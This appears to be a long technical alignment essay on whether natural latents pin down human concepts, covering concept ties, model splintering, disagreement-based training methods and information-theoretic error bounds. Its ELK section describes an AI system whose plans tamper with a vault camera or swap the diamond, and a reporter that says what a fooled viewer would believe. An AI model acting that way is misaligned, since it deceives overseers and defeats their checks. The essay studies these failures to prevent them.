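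Wentworth and Lorell's most common examples are gases, dice, coins, trees and dogs. One reader who set out to collect harder examples noticed that they rarely discuss anything like friendship, loyalty or goodness, and another doubted whether even "chair" qualifies. Stools, rocking chairs, office chairs and airplane seats vary widely in shape and material. They are united by the fact that one person can sit on them, whereas dogs are united by having similar bodies. A defender could say that chairs all fit the human body, so a system that understands people will also understand chairs. That may well be true, but the latent would then be partly about people, and it would not settle whether a beanbag is a chair.

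"Honest" is harder still. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home as food, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest. An ambush in war deceives the enemy, but many people see it as different from luring soldiers into a trap with a white flag. "Dishonest" could cover all deliberate deception, or only deception that abuses a form of communication both sides rely on. Both readings would cover everyday lies between neighbors. The difference may be partly moral, because calling something dishonest usually implies that it is wrong, and mediation and redundancy do not measure that. A reader of the list of examples worried that honesty might make sense only between agents at a similar level who trade with each other. If so, an AI system far more capable than people could deceive them without counting as dishonest.

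## The case for detecting ties and acting with caution

The objections so far apply to a system that picks one candidate and keeps to it. A system could instead keep both readings of "dishonest", detect when they give different answers, and wait for someone to decide. On this view, even a large tie is harmless as long as the system detects the contested cases.

### What holds on every candidate

Under supervaluationism, which Lewis took from van Fraassen, such a system can assert what is true on every candidate (super-true) and deny what is false on every candidate. Anything else is indeterminate, and a careful speaker neither asserts nor denies it. An example is "this coin is an A" said of a fair coin.

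The rule applies to whole statements rather than to single words. "This coin is an A or a B" is super-true of a fair coin, because the coin is an A on one reading and a B on the other, even though neither half is super-true alone. If the person wants every A and every B melted, the system can melt the fair coins without asking, whereas a system that stopped at every contested word would stop here unnecessarily.

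The outcome also depends on which candidates are on the list. If we add a third candidate, under which a fair coin is neither an A nor a B, the same statement becomes indeterminate. Adding a candidate can make a settled statement indeterminate but never the reverse, so a longer list makes a system more cautious and less useful.

### From rule to procedure

We can turn this rule into a procedure for ties. The system keeps every candidate that fits past use and has mediation and redundancy errors below some threshold. Before each decision, it works out what it would do under each candidate. If they all lead to the same action, it takes that action. If not, it does something acceptable under all of them, such as setting the coin aside, and asks.

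The uniqueness theorem helps here because it implies that a short list of very natural candidates over the same observables can disagree only rarely. If one coin in 1,000 is fair, the system would set aside one coin in 1,000.

How rare contested cases are makes no difference to whether the system should ask about one it has found. Suppose a question costs c, a wrong choice costs L, and the system would choose wrongly with probability q. Asking is then better than guessing when

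c < q × L

In an exact tie between two candidates, q is one half. If a question costs $5, the system should guess about a fair coin worth $1 and ask about one worth $1 million. The rarity of ties affects only the total cost of asking and whether a detector is worth building. A million coins would include about 1,000 fair ones, and asking about each separately would cost $5,000. But the question is the same for all of them, so one answer may be enough.

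Natural latents can also spare the system from listing candidates, such as the 1,024 ways of extending "A" to ten new types of coin. Once it has the variable with one value for each type, it can flag any coin whose type never came up in past use. This shortcut is overcautious, since the system would also ask about a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, which most people would call an A. The shortcut fails if every coin has its own bias, because then almost every coin is a new type.

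### Ambiguous questions in the ELK report

The best-known work on getting an AI system to report what it knows deliberately sets aside ambiguous questions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. People approve the plans whose predicted video looks good, but the video would look just as good if a plan swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. ELK therefore adds a "reporter", a part of the system trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

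People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge, and two different reporters fit those cases perfectly. One translates the system's internal information into human terms, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ when the tampering is good enough to fool that person.

This resembles a tie, but one of the reporters is wrong. If the diamond is gone, anyone who knew all the facts would say so. But people who know everything about a fair coin may still disagree about whether it counts as "A".

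Christiano and colleagues use a worst-case standard, under which one plausible failure is enough to reject a method. But a failure counts only if the system gives an "unambiguously wrong" answer while knowing better. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake is clearly robbery. Replacing its atoms one by one over many years is a borderline case, and they don't test methods on it. A method must work even if the system's thinking is very alien, but the system need not give any particular answer to a question that a fully informed person would still find ambiguous.

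Christiano and colleagues do require an AI system to be honest about how a borderline case came about. If it builds a strawberry from scratch, they don't mind whether it calls the result a strawberry, but it mustn't say that the strawberry grew on a plant. Similarly, if someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, it may or may not be the same chair, but it would be false to say that nothing has happened to it.

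Their hardest example involves people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. They would like the system to say that miasma was present if ten guests fall ill after a party, because people use the word to explain a pattern that has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, the system should say that there was no miasma. But they would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a convincing failure, because the concept is too poor to support clear statements.

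These examples suggest how a system could ask about a tie. It could say that a coin lands heads half the time, which is true on every candidate, and ask the person whether to call the coin an A.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that unambiguous answers are enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe, those people can leave the hard questions to their wiser future selves. They also argue that any ambiguity about whether people are alive, healthy or happy is a warning, because it means something has already gone wrong.

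The case of Bruce Tucker shows the limits of this argument. Something had gone wrong for him, but a warning would not have settled whether the surgeons could take his heart. The ambiguity also came from the ventilator, which saves lives, so new technology can make an old concept ambiguous even when things are going well.

### Model splintering

Christiano and colleagues mention a related problem, model splintering, which they call "the 'other half'" of the translation problem and set aside. Armstrong addresses it in *Generalised models*. A concept splinters when a system moves to a better model and the old concept could carry over in several conflicting ways. One of his examples is the Newtonian concept of "total rest mass", which splinters in special relativity.

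Armstrong describes a model by its features, the environments it covers and the probabilities it assigns. A refinement is a model that covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. A function q takes each environment in the new model, or at least each one that the old model covered, to its coarser description in the old one. If R is a reward defined in the old model, a new reward R* is a "refactoring" of R when it gives the same score wherever the old model applied:

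R*(e) = R(q(e))

He borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which a factory sorts "rubes" (smooth red cubes) from "bleggs" (furry blue eggs). Suppose the old reward counts red objects. In a model that also includes texture, counting red objects and counting smooth ones are both refactorings of that reward, and they agree on every rube and blegg. If a world with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs also contains a single furry red cube, the two rewards disagree about that cube, so the concept has splintered, however improbable the cube was. The test therefore detects the kind of case that an average in bits hides.

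Without some restriction on which refactorings count, every concept would splinter, because a rule like "count the red objects except that one" also fits the past data. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which can be defined simply in terms of the new features, though he doesn't define "simply" precisely.

Mediation and redundancy can't replace that restriction. Suppose a few A coins have a scratch that shows up in both batches of observations, and none of the labeled coins has one. "A, not counting scratched coins" is then almost as natural as "A", because each groups one rare type with a common one. A system that relied only on the two conditions would have to ask about scratched coins and every other recognizable oddity missing from the labeled coins. It also needs some measure of simplicity or similarity.

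Armstrong also shows why a system should compare its current concept with the original examples, not just with the previous version of the concept. Suppose every red object in training was a cube. The system first moves to a wider world, still seeing only color, and keeps counting red objects. It then learns to see shape and still counts red objects. Neither step looks ambiguous, but the training examples never showed whether the person cared about color or shape.

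His proposals resemble the procedure for ties. A system should ask for feedback when its reward splinters, and otherwise act more conservatively the more the reward has splintered. He presents this as an improvement on quantilizers, whose fraction q doesn't indicate when caution is needed. The most cautious version, which he takes from earlier work on reward design, scores each plan by its worst result on any remaining reward. With C1 and C2, the system would melt only the coins that count as A under both.

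Armstrong separates two kinds of ignorance. Sometimes the system is confused and a person could easily correct it, so more feedback helps. At other times the person's own concept has split into several. "Honor" once covered reputation, chastity, personal integrity and the duty to take revenge, though people who used the word felt it was one thing. Homer would have had no existing answer if asked which of them he meant. Armstrong thinks people in such cases choose how to extend the concept, though some choices are clearly better than others.

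### Training predictors to disagree

Both approaches need a way to find contested cases. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes an early method for doing this automatically. One of its motivating examples is chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, where many of the patients already have a thin tube in place to treat the condition. A classifier trained on these X-rays can learn to detect the tube, and then do badly on patients who haven't been treated yet.

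Their method uses labeled training data and unlabeled data from the new setting. It trains one network with several output "heads" that make separate predictions. Every head has to fit the labels. On the unlabeled data, training pushes each pair of heads toward statistical independence by penalizing the information their predictions share. Rewarding disagreement would work less well, because a head could use the same feature as another head and reverse the answer. The method then obtains labels for the cases where the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets the most right.

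In one test, all the training pictures showed waterbirds over water or landbirds over land, so bird and background explained the labels equally well. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst. Their method, which used 16 extra labels to choose between two heads, scored 82.4%. An ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8%, and using labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%. The labels helped little unless training had produced two predictors that differed in the right way. In another test, which paired pictures of digits with pictures of vehicles, a single label was enough to pick the better head.

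The method is not always the best. On a standard dataset of celebrity faces, it reached 55% accuracy on the worst group, while a rival method reached 81% when tuned using group labels.

*Agree to Disagree* proposed a similar approach at about the same time, training models to agree on the training data and disagree on new data. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) study the case where a misleading feature predicts the training labels perfectly. They point out that most earlier work used labeled examples that break the correlation. Without such examples, they consider the correct generalization "fundamentally underspecified", and they propose learning a set of concepts.

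The coin example shows that selective disagreement suits ties better than independence does. When one coin in 1,000 is fair, C1 and C2 share about 0.99 bits of information. Two yes-or-no predictions can share at most one bit, so the correct pair scores almost as badly as possible on independence. Even when a fifth of the coins are fair, C1 and C2 share 0.42 bits. Strong pressure toward independence would push the heads away from both candidates and toward some pair that disagrees about ordinary coins.

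Evidence suggests that this kind of mismatch matters in practice. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) proves, for a simple task in two dimensions, that the best way to reward diversity depends on how often the misleading feature goes with the true one in the unlabeled data. Tuning the strength of the reward doesn't make up for a poor match. The paper also proves that there are many predictors that differ from one another and all fail to generalize.

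Someone also has to supply unlabeled data that contains contested cases. This is easy for the coins, since a pile of 5,000 almost certainly contains a fair one, but nobody in Newton's day could have supplied a fast proton. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, add that training models to disagree on supplied samples takes a lot of computation, though Lee and colleagues estimate that a training step takes only about twice as much as usual.

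### When the candidates agree and are wrong

A system that relies on disagreement can miss errors that its predictors share. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) notes that two classifiers, each with error rate ε, can disagree on any fraction of cases from 0 to 2ε. If every candidate on the list classifies fair coins as A, the system will melt all the fair coins without asking first.

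Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters by different methods and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. This applies the supervaluationist rule to "the diamond is safe". They expect even a single report of tampering to be informative, because a reporter that goes wrong will probably do so by giving the answer a person would have given. They warn that this reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for being "diverse for diversity's sake", which is roughly what the disagreement methods do. If one head disagrees with the others, that may then show only that the training produced the disagreement it rewarded. Such disagreement is good enough for choosing which cases to ask about, but a system that rejected a plan whenever any head disagreed might reject nearly all plans.

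### Whether the person can answer

Asking a person helps only if they understand the difference. In the vault example, the two reporters disagree about exactly those plans where tampering fools the viewer. If the system asks the viewer to label those plans, the viewer will say the diamond is safe, and the system will keep the wrong reporter.

One sentence of explanation may be enough for someone to choose between tied concepts in the fair coin example, but a Newtonian would have to learn some relativity before choosing between two kinds of mass. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to teach people what a system has learned, but they think this could take far more computation than training the system did.

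They would rather spread the decision over time. A person chooses someone to decide for them, usually themselves a day later, and that person chooses in turn. This leaves the hard questions to people who have had longer to learn. They admit that small errors could build up along the chain, as they can in any life. Someone could also steer the chain, for instance with an advertisement that gradually changes what a person values. They tentatively suggest comparing many futures that looked equally good in advance and distrusting a conclusion that appears in only one of them. A system could similarly check an answer about fair coins by seeing whether it stays the same when the question is asked in several equally fair ways.

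### The price of waiting

The procedure also assumes that some option is acceptable under every candidate. A coin can be set aside with almost no loss, but a surgeon who took organs only from people dead by both criteria would have to wait for the heart to stop, and would lose the transplants that the neurological criterion made possible. Waiting favors one side of the tie, and patients who need a transplant may die as a result.

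Selection increases the drawbacks of caution. In 99.3% of piles of 5,000 coins, the gambler who wanted the A coin that lands heads most often will be asking about a contested fair coin, so a system that chose first and checked afterwards would have to stop almost every time. If it instead removed the contested coins before searching and handed over the best coin that is an A on both candidates, it would seldom need to ask. But if the gambler would have settled on C1, they would get a coin that lands heads about 10% of the time when the pile contained one that does so half the time.

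Removing contested cases works only for those the system can recognize. Suppose contested cases make up 0.1% of all cases, the system recognizes nine in ten of them, and the unrecognized ones score higher than any ordinary case. A search for the highest-scoring of 5,000 options will end on an unrecognized contested case 39% of the time. With 50,000 options the figure is 99.3%, the same as for a search through 5,000 with no detector.

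## Whether uniqueness survives small differences in prediction

A system can look for candidates only in its own model, but the person's concept belongs to the person's model. The uniqueness theorem connects the two models only if they assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. A system with far more data than the person will not meet that condition.

A small difference in predictions can change a candidate's mediation error by a large factor. Suppose the person thinks one coin in a million is fair, while the system correctly puts the share at one in 1,000. Relying on the person's predictions then takes only about 0.009 extra bits per coin, which is the KL divergence between the two models. Yet candidate C1's mediation error is about 0.00002 bits under the person's predictions and 500 times as large, 0.0104 bits, under the system's. The larger error is still small enough to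 do no harm here.

Wentworth and Lorell hoped that whenever two agents' predictions are close in KL divergence, their natural latents contain nearly the same information. In June 2024, they showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that this is not always true.

### A million-bit channel

The counterexample is a channel whose input, X1, is a random string of a million bits and whose output, X2, is another string of the same length. The channel either copies its input perfectly or is broken and outputs random noise independent of the input. Alice gives a probability of 2^-50, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken. Bob gives the same probability to it copying.

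To find the KL divergence, compare the probabilities they give to what each expects to see. Alice expects two equal strings. She gives any particular pair of equal strings a probability of about 2^-1,000,000, and Bob gives it

2^-50 × 2^-1,000,000

Bob's probability is lower by a factor of 2^50, so the divergence is about 50 bits. Bob expects two different strings and gives any particular pair a probability of about 2^-2,000,000. Alice's probability for that pair is lower by a factor of 2^50, so the divergence is about 50 bits in this direction too.

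Alice has a very good natural latent, the input string itself. It mediates exactly, and X1 determines it exactly. X2 fails to determine it only if the channel is noise, which leaves a million bits of uncertainty with probability 2^-50. Her redundancy error is therefore about

2^-50 × 1,000,000 ≈ 2^-30 bits

or a billionth of a bit. Bob's natural latent is a constant, which has no redundancy error. Its mediation error is the information he expects the strings to share, which is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are millions of times closer to natural than C1 and C2 were, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

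For a channel of N bits, where each agent gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2^-k, the quantities are as follows.

| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, in either direction | k bits |
| Error of each agent's natural latent | N × 2^-k bits |
| Difference between the latents | N bits |

If we allow each latent an error of 0.01 bits and keep the divergence at 50 bits, N can be as large as 11 trillion. Each additional bit of divergence doubles N. This growth rules out any bound on the difference proportional to the divergence or to a fixed power of it.

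A variation that is not in the post shows that the divergence can be smaller than 50 bits. Suppose the channel operates on one day in 10,000, anyone who sees either end can tell whether it is operating, and Alice and Bob agree about all other days. Averaged over all days, the divergence between them is 0.005 bits, but their latents differ by 100 bits.

### A mismatch rather than a tie

Each agent's predictions rule out one of the two candidates, so the channel does not produce a tie. Under Alice's predictions, a constant has a mediation error of about a million bits, because she expects the two strings to match. Under Bob's predictions, the input string has a redundancy error of about a million bits, because he expects the output to reveal nothing about it. The uniqueness theorem still holds for each agent separately, so each has a nearly unique latent, but the two latents differ. The same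 would be true if Alice were a person and Bob an AI system.

This is worse than a tie for the procedure that detects ties, because Bob would find only the constant and never ask. To notice the problem, he would have to model Alice's predictions as well as his own and work out which latents are natural under hers.

A commenter on the post worried that several concepts could fit one natural latent and still work very differently. Another replied that the example shows something else, since Alice and Bob "live in very epistemically different worlds". They also doubted that a language model's training data differs from human experience the way Alice's predictions differ from Bob's. The first commenter answered that people had hoped to share a latent just by pointing at the same observables, which are public. An agent's probabilities are internal and may be too complicated to compare. The counterexample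 shows that sharing the observables is not enough, whether or not real agents ever differ as much as Alice and Bob.

### Whether an update should change concepts

Several commenters questioned whether natural latents ought to survive such a difference. One imagined two rival theories for predicting human brain activity. A short paper with a clever experiment could decide between them, and its readers would rightly start to describe the brain in different terms. The number of bits in the update is a poor guide to its importance, because researchers could learn the same result from the raw data, the full paper or the abstract. Another commenter compared the example to a phase change, where a small difference in conditions produces a large difference in behavior, but would have been more comfortable if such points were rare.

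This reply has some force for the channel, because Alice and Bob could settle their disagreement quickly. If the first 50 bits of output match the input, Bob will think copying and noise are equally likely. After 100 matching bits, he will favor copying by 2^50 to one. If the channel is noise, Alice will give up her hypothesis at the first bit that doesn't match. They will always agree after seeing less than a hundredth of a percent of the string.

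But this works only if both see the evidence before anyone acts on the concept. A person may write an instruction years before a system carries it out, and by then the system may have learned something the person never will.

Another commenter doubted that a realistic agent would look for one latent over everything it thinks possible. People who hold two incompatible hypotheses usually keep a separate picture of the world for each and try to find out which is right, rather than averaging them. If Alice and Bob did this, they would have the same two latents and disagree only about which one applied, so translation would be easy.

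A commenter on *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* noted that a system could check whether it is in this position by testing whether its latent survives a change in the mixture's weights. If copying and noise are equally likely, the input string and the constant each have an error of about 500,000 bits. Neither latent survives the change, so the system's concept depends on an open question. Dividing one's beliefs into the right hypotheses is difficult, because the same distribution can be a mixture in many ways. Alice, for example, has to treat a one-in-a-quadrillion chance as a separate hypothesis.

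### Another measure of distance

Wentworth and Lorell concede that Alice's and Bob's predictions are intuitively very different, and suggest that KL divergence may be the wrong way to measure closeness. At a divergence of 50 bits, an event can be nearly certain under one set of predictions and have a one-in-a-quadrillion chance under the other. They are reluctant to give up KL divergence because it fits into the rest of information theory and into thermodynamics, where they hope to use these results. One commenter proposed calling two sets of predictions close if they would lead someone to act in similar ways, but did not work out such a measure.

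The total variation distance τ is the largest gap between the probabilities that two agents assign to any one event. It gives a partial guarantee, by an argument that is not from the literature. For Alice and Bob, τ is almost 1, because she is nearly sure that the strings match and he is nearly sure that they don't.

Now take two agents for whom τ is small, and suppose each agent's latent is exactly natural under that agent's own predictions. One can read Alice's latent off X1 or off X2. Alice gives no probability to the two readings being different, so Bob gives it at most τ. Once Bob knows his own latent, X1 and X2 are independent in his model, and so are the two readings. Two independent readings can't match more often than the likeliest value of one of them comes up. By Bob's probabilities, therefore, someone who always guesses the likeliest value will be right at least as often as the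 readings match:

P(wrong guess of Alice's latent from Bob's) ≤ τ

If the latents are only approximately natural, the limit becomes τ + r + √(0.35m), where r is Alice's redundancy error and m is Bob's mediation error. If both errors are 0.01 bits, the extra terms add about seven percentage points.

When the channel operates on one day in 10,000, τ is about 0.0001. The latents differ by a million bits on those days and agree on all others. This restores the claim that disagreements are rare, but not that they are harmless.

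τ is hard to keep small when the observables are rich. Suppose one agent thinks a coin lands heads 50% of the time and another thinks 51%. Then τ is 1% for one flip, 25% for 1,000 flips, and 99.8% for 100,000 flips. Two models that nearly agree about every detail of a long video may therefore have a τ close to 1, which would make the limit useless. The agents could apply the limit to a few coarse observables instead, if natural latents exist over those.

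### Latents built by resampling

The same two distributions also have natural latents that are less fragile. To build one, an agent draws a new X1 at random from the values it considers likely given the observed X2. It then draws a new X2 in the same way, given the observed X1. The pair of new draws is the latent.

Alice gives each draw a 2^-50 chance of being noise and otherwise expects a copy of the observed strings. Bob reverses these probabilities. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the strings. But *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value reveals.

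The 100 bits come from counting faults. Suppose the channel is noise and Bob's two draws are unrelated strings. Alice expects copying in the channel and in each of the two draws. A fault in any one of these would explain why the draws don't match, but all three must have failed for the observed strings to be unrelated to the draws and to each other. The two extra faults, each with a probability of 2^-50, account for the 100 bits. If instead the draws are equal, as Alice expects, Bob will conclude that the observed strings equal them too, since two noisy draws would practically never match. So if Alice told Bob the value of her latent, he would draw almost the same conclusions as she does.

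A result that Wentworth and Lorell added to the post in July 2024 extends this to any two distributions, but the bound grows with n, the number of variables. One can see where the factor comes from by comparing the agents' joint distributions of data and latent. The data contribute the original divergence once, and each resampled variable adds at most the same amount again:

disagreement about what the latent reveals ≤ (n + 1) × KL divergence

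The bound allows 150 bits for the channel, and about 50,000 bits for 1,000 variables with the same divergence. Wentworth and Lorell call it "mediocre" and expect that someone can greatly reduce the factor. They suggest working with only a few variables at a time, which they think is fine for most uses.

Even the figure of 100 bits does little to show that ties are harmless, since the choice between C1 and C2 for a given coin is a single bit. Bob's resampled latent also fails the stricter redundancy condition that Wentworth and Lorell adopted in 2025, because neither observable determines the latent's roughly two million random bits.

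### Program length instead of probability

Wentworth and Lorell have also considered judging both agents' latents by a single "true" distribution of the environment. This would remove the mismatch by definition, but neither agent can observe all of that distribution, so each would have to estimate it.

The solution they now favor replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* presents it using an idealized reasoner, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, that looks for the shortest programs that reproduce its data. In its example, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender brings what the customer expected. The puzzle is how the customer and bartender agreed on a category after so little communication.

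The data are strings of bits, x1 to xn, one for each drink that both of them can see. A latent is now also a string. It satisfies mediation if the shortest way to describe all the drinks, or very nearly the shortest, is to state the latent once and then add a separate string of details for each drink. It satisfies redundancy if, for every single drink, the latent plus some details is also close to the shortest description of that drink. If two strings both meet these conditions, a short program can compute either from the other. The length of that program is at most a constant multiple of

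errors in the two conditions + log K(x)

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs all the data.

The channel causes no trouble here, because the latent depends on the strings that appeared. If the output equals the input, the shortest description states the string once, and that string is the latent. If the output is unrelated, the latent is empty. Alice and Bob can both see which happened. A difference in their starting assumptions has only a limited effect, since it corresponds to a difference in the computers that run their programs. The errors grow by the number of bits needed to simulate one computer on the other, so a 50-bit difference adds roughly 50 bits instead of a million.

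This version assumes that both agents observe the same strings and divide the world into the same drinks, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". The agents may use background knowledge to shorten their descriptions, but only knowledge that each expects the other to have. A reader objected that this avoids the problem, because it assumes that the agents agree on the data. An AI system that has learned from measurements no person could take in does not satisfy that assumption.

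The customer and the bartender also need the drinks to divide into categories, so that all the drinks in a category share a latent and drinks in different categories have nothing in common beyond the background knowledge. If such a division exists, it is unique. But there is no such division if some drinks share a color, others share a strength, and the two groupings overlap, as size and flavor did in the boxes of donuts. The customer may then order by color while the bartender serves by strength. The post doesn't settle how well the division tolerates approximation, and a reviewer noted that it doesn't prove that these latents exist in any example.

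The logarithm also allows about 20 bits of slack for a million bits of random data, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. This is negligible for a latent with a million bits of content, but a yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, so the theorem would count C1 and C2 as equivalent for any given coin even if they classified it differently.

### Trained models with similar outputs

Research on neural networks has found a related failure, this time with KL divergences close to zero. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that turn each input x into a list of d numbers, f(x), and each possible output y into another such list, g(y). The model makes an output more probable the better the two lists line up:

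P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Standard image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 have this form. Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their lists are varied enough to use all d dimensions, their internal representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. Like the uniqueness theorem for natural latents, this result requires exact agreement.

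Nielsen and colleagues prove that two classifiers can make nearly identical predictions, as measured by KL divergence, and still have very different representations. In their construction, each label is an arrow from a central point, and every input lies closest to the arrow of its correct label. A second model has the same arrows shuffled among the labels, with the inputs moved along with them. Lengthening all the arrows in both models pushes the probability of the correct label towards one, so both models come arbitrarily close to a perfect training score and the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. Lengthening the arrows doesn't move the inputs, and for some shuffles no linear transformation turns one layout into the other. The models still differ in the probabilities they assign to wrong labels, but these become too small to affect the divergence much.

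In a simulation of this construction, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 units reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between the two sets of representations, which would be 1 for a perfect linear match, never rose above 0.001.

They also trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using only two dimensions so they could plot the results. The two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18. In one, the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The correlation was 0.55. The experiment shows that training can shuffle the clusters, but the divergence between these networks was about 1.1, which is not small, so it doesn't test what happens when predictions nearly agree.

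The result is also weaker evidence against natural latents than it may seem, because Nielsen and colleagues count representations as similar only if a linear transformation nearly relates them, whereas two latents are isomorphic if any function relates them. Trucks formed a cluster in both networks, so someone could translate "truck" by matching the clusters. The arrangement of the clusters may still matter for a picture that falls between two of them, since the picture has different neighbors in each network, and such pictures are likely to be the contested cases.

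Similarity returns under a stricter measure of distance. Nielsen and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, and measure how much the gap between them varies across inputs and across labels after rescaling. Because of the logarithm, it makes a large difference whether a model gives a wrong label a chance of one in a million or one in a billion. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

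2dε

For two dimensions, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. With 1,000 dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.0005. Nielsen and colleagues say the bound is not tight.

Nielsen and colleagues found some evidence that larger networks converge. They used an artificial task, labeling points on a plane by their direction from the center. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. Wider networks were closer together by the stricter measure and had more similar representations.

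The measure would be hard to apply to a person and an AI system, because it depends heavily on the probabilities of events that both consider nearly impossible. Few people could say whether they think something has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance.

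## How small the errors are in practice

The argument that ties are harmless works only if the errors are small. To guarantee that two candidates disagree in at most 1.5% of cases, each must satisfy mediation and redundancy to within 0.01 bits. The uniqueness theorem doesn't imply that latents with errors this small exist.

Information theorists asked what two variables have in common decades before anyone defined natural latents. The usual measure is the mutual information I(X1;X2), the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. But there may be no variable that contains exactly those bits. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2023) point out that one generally can't split two variables into private parts and a common part that contains all of the mutual information and nothing else.

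### Two kinds of common information

In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner proposed counting only what someone could work out with certainty from either variable alone:

C_GK = the largest H(Z) for which Z = f(X1) = g(X2)

This is the entropy of the largest exactly redundant variable. In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked how much information a variable must contain to explain the whole dependence between X1 and X2:

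C_W = the smallest I(X1,X2;W) for which W makes X1 and X2 independent

Here W is an exact mediator. The mutual information always lies between the two:

C_GK ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C_W

An exact natural latent exists only when C_GK, the mutual information and C_W are all equal. Suppose N is an exact natural latent. Because N mediates, everything X1 reveals about X2 is also in N. X2 also determines N, so the mutual information equals H(N). C_GK is at least H(N) because N is redundant, and C_W is at most H(N) because N mediates. The inequalities then force all three to equal H(N). Conversely, if C_GK equals C_W, the largest redundant variable accounts for all the mutual information, so it mediates and is a natural latent.

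A little noise is enough to create a gap. Suppose X1 records a fair coin flip, and X2 usually copies X1 but occasionally records a fresh flip instead.

| Share of copies replaced | C_GK | Mutual information | C_W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0 bits | 0.955 bits | 0.995 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits | 0.714 bits | 0.942 bits |
| 20% | 0 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.873 bits |

With any noise, every combination of X1 and X2 is possible, so a function of X1 is certain to match a function of X2 only if both are constant. C_GK depends only on which combinations can occur, not on how likely they are, so even slight noise drops it from one bit to zero, while the mutual information falls gradually as noise increases.

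This matters less once we allow small errors. At 1% noise, X1 is a latent with no mediation error, and someone who sees only X2 has 0.045 bits of uncertainty about X1. By symmetry, X2 is an equally natural latent, so the two tie. They disagree one time in 200.

### A lower limit on the errors

The limit on how small the mediation and redundancy errors can be together is simplest for the weaker redundancy condition, which allows stochastic latents. Its error for X1 is I(Λ;X2|X1), which is how much X2 reveals about the latent to someone who already knows X1. The stricter condition allows only deterministic latents, which each observable determines, and its error for X1 is H(Λ|X1). The weaker error is never larger than the stricter one, so any lower limit on it applies to both.

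The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X2;Λ)

I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(X2;Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ) − I(X1;X2)

Adding the two lines removes I(X2;Λ):

sum of redundancy errors = I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;X2) + mediation error

For any distribution, any latent with zero mediation error must contain at least C_W bits about the observables, so the redundancy errors add up to at least C_W − I(X1;X2). In the coin example with 20% noise, this lower bound is 0.34 bits, so at least one of the two redundancy errors is 0.17 bits or more.

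For two measurements that follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution with correlation ρ between 0 and 1, there is an exact formula for each quantity. C_GK is zero, and

I(X1;X2) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

C_W = ½ log₂[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

The gap between them is log₂(1 + ρ), so with exact mediation at least one redundancy error is ½ log₂(1 + ρ) or more. This lower bound rises toward half a bit as the measurements become more alike. It drops to zero only when the measurements are identical, because either one is then an exact natural latent.

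A latent can do better by leaving some of the dependence unexplained. Let r be the correlation at which two Gaussian variables would share exactly as many bits as the latent leaves unexplained. Sula and Gastpar solved Wyner's problem for Gaussian variables with such an allowance, and their solution implies

larger redundancy error ≥ ½ log₂[(1 + ρ) / (1 + r)]

At a correlation of 0.8, the measurements share 0.74 bits, and explaining all of them forces a redundancy error of 0.42 bits. Leaving 0.05 bits unexplained reduces this to 0.26 bits. The last column of the table shows how low all the errors can be kept at once.

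| Correlation | Shared information | Redundancy error with exact mediation | Lowest level for all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.74 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.83 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.21 bits |

The limit is lower for weakly correlated measurements only because they share so little that a constant nearly mediates between them. For closely correlated measurements, no latent has all its errors below about 0.2 bits. With errors that large, the theorem allows two tied candidates to disagree in up to 31% of cases.

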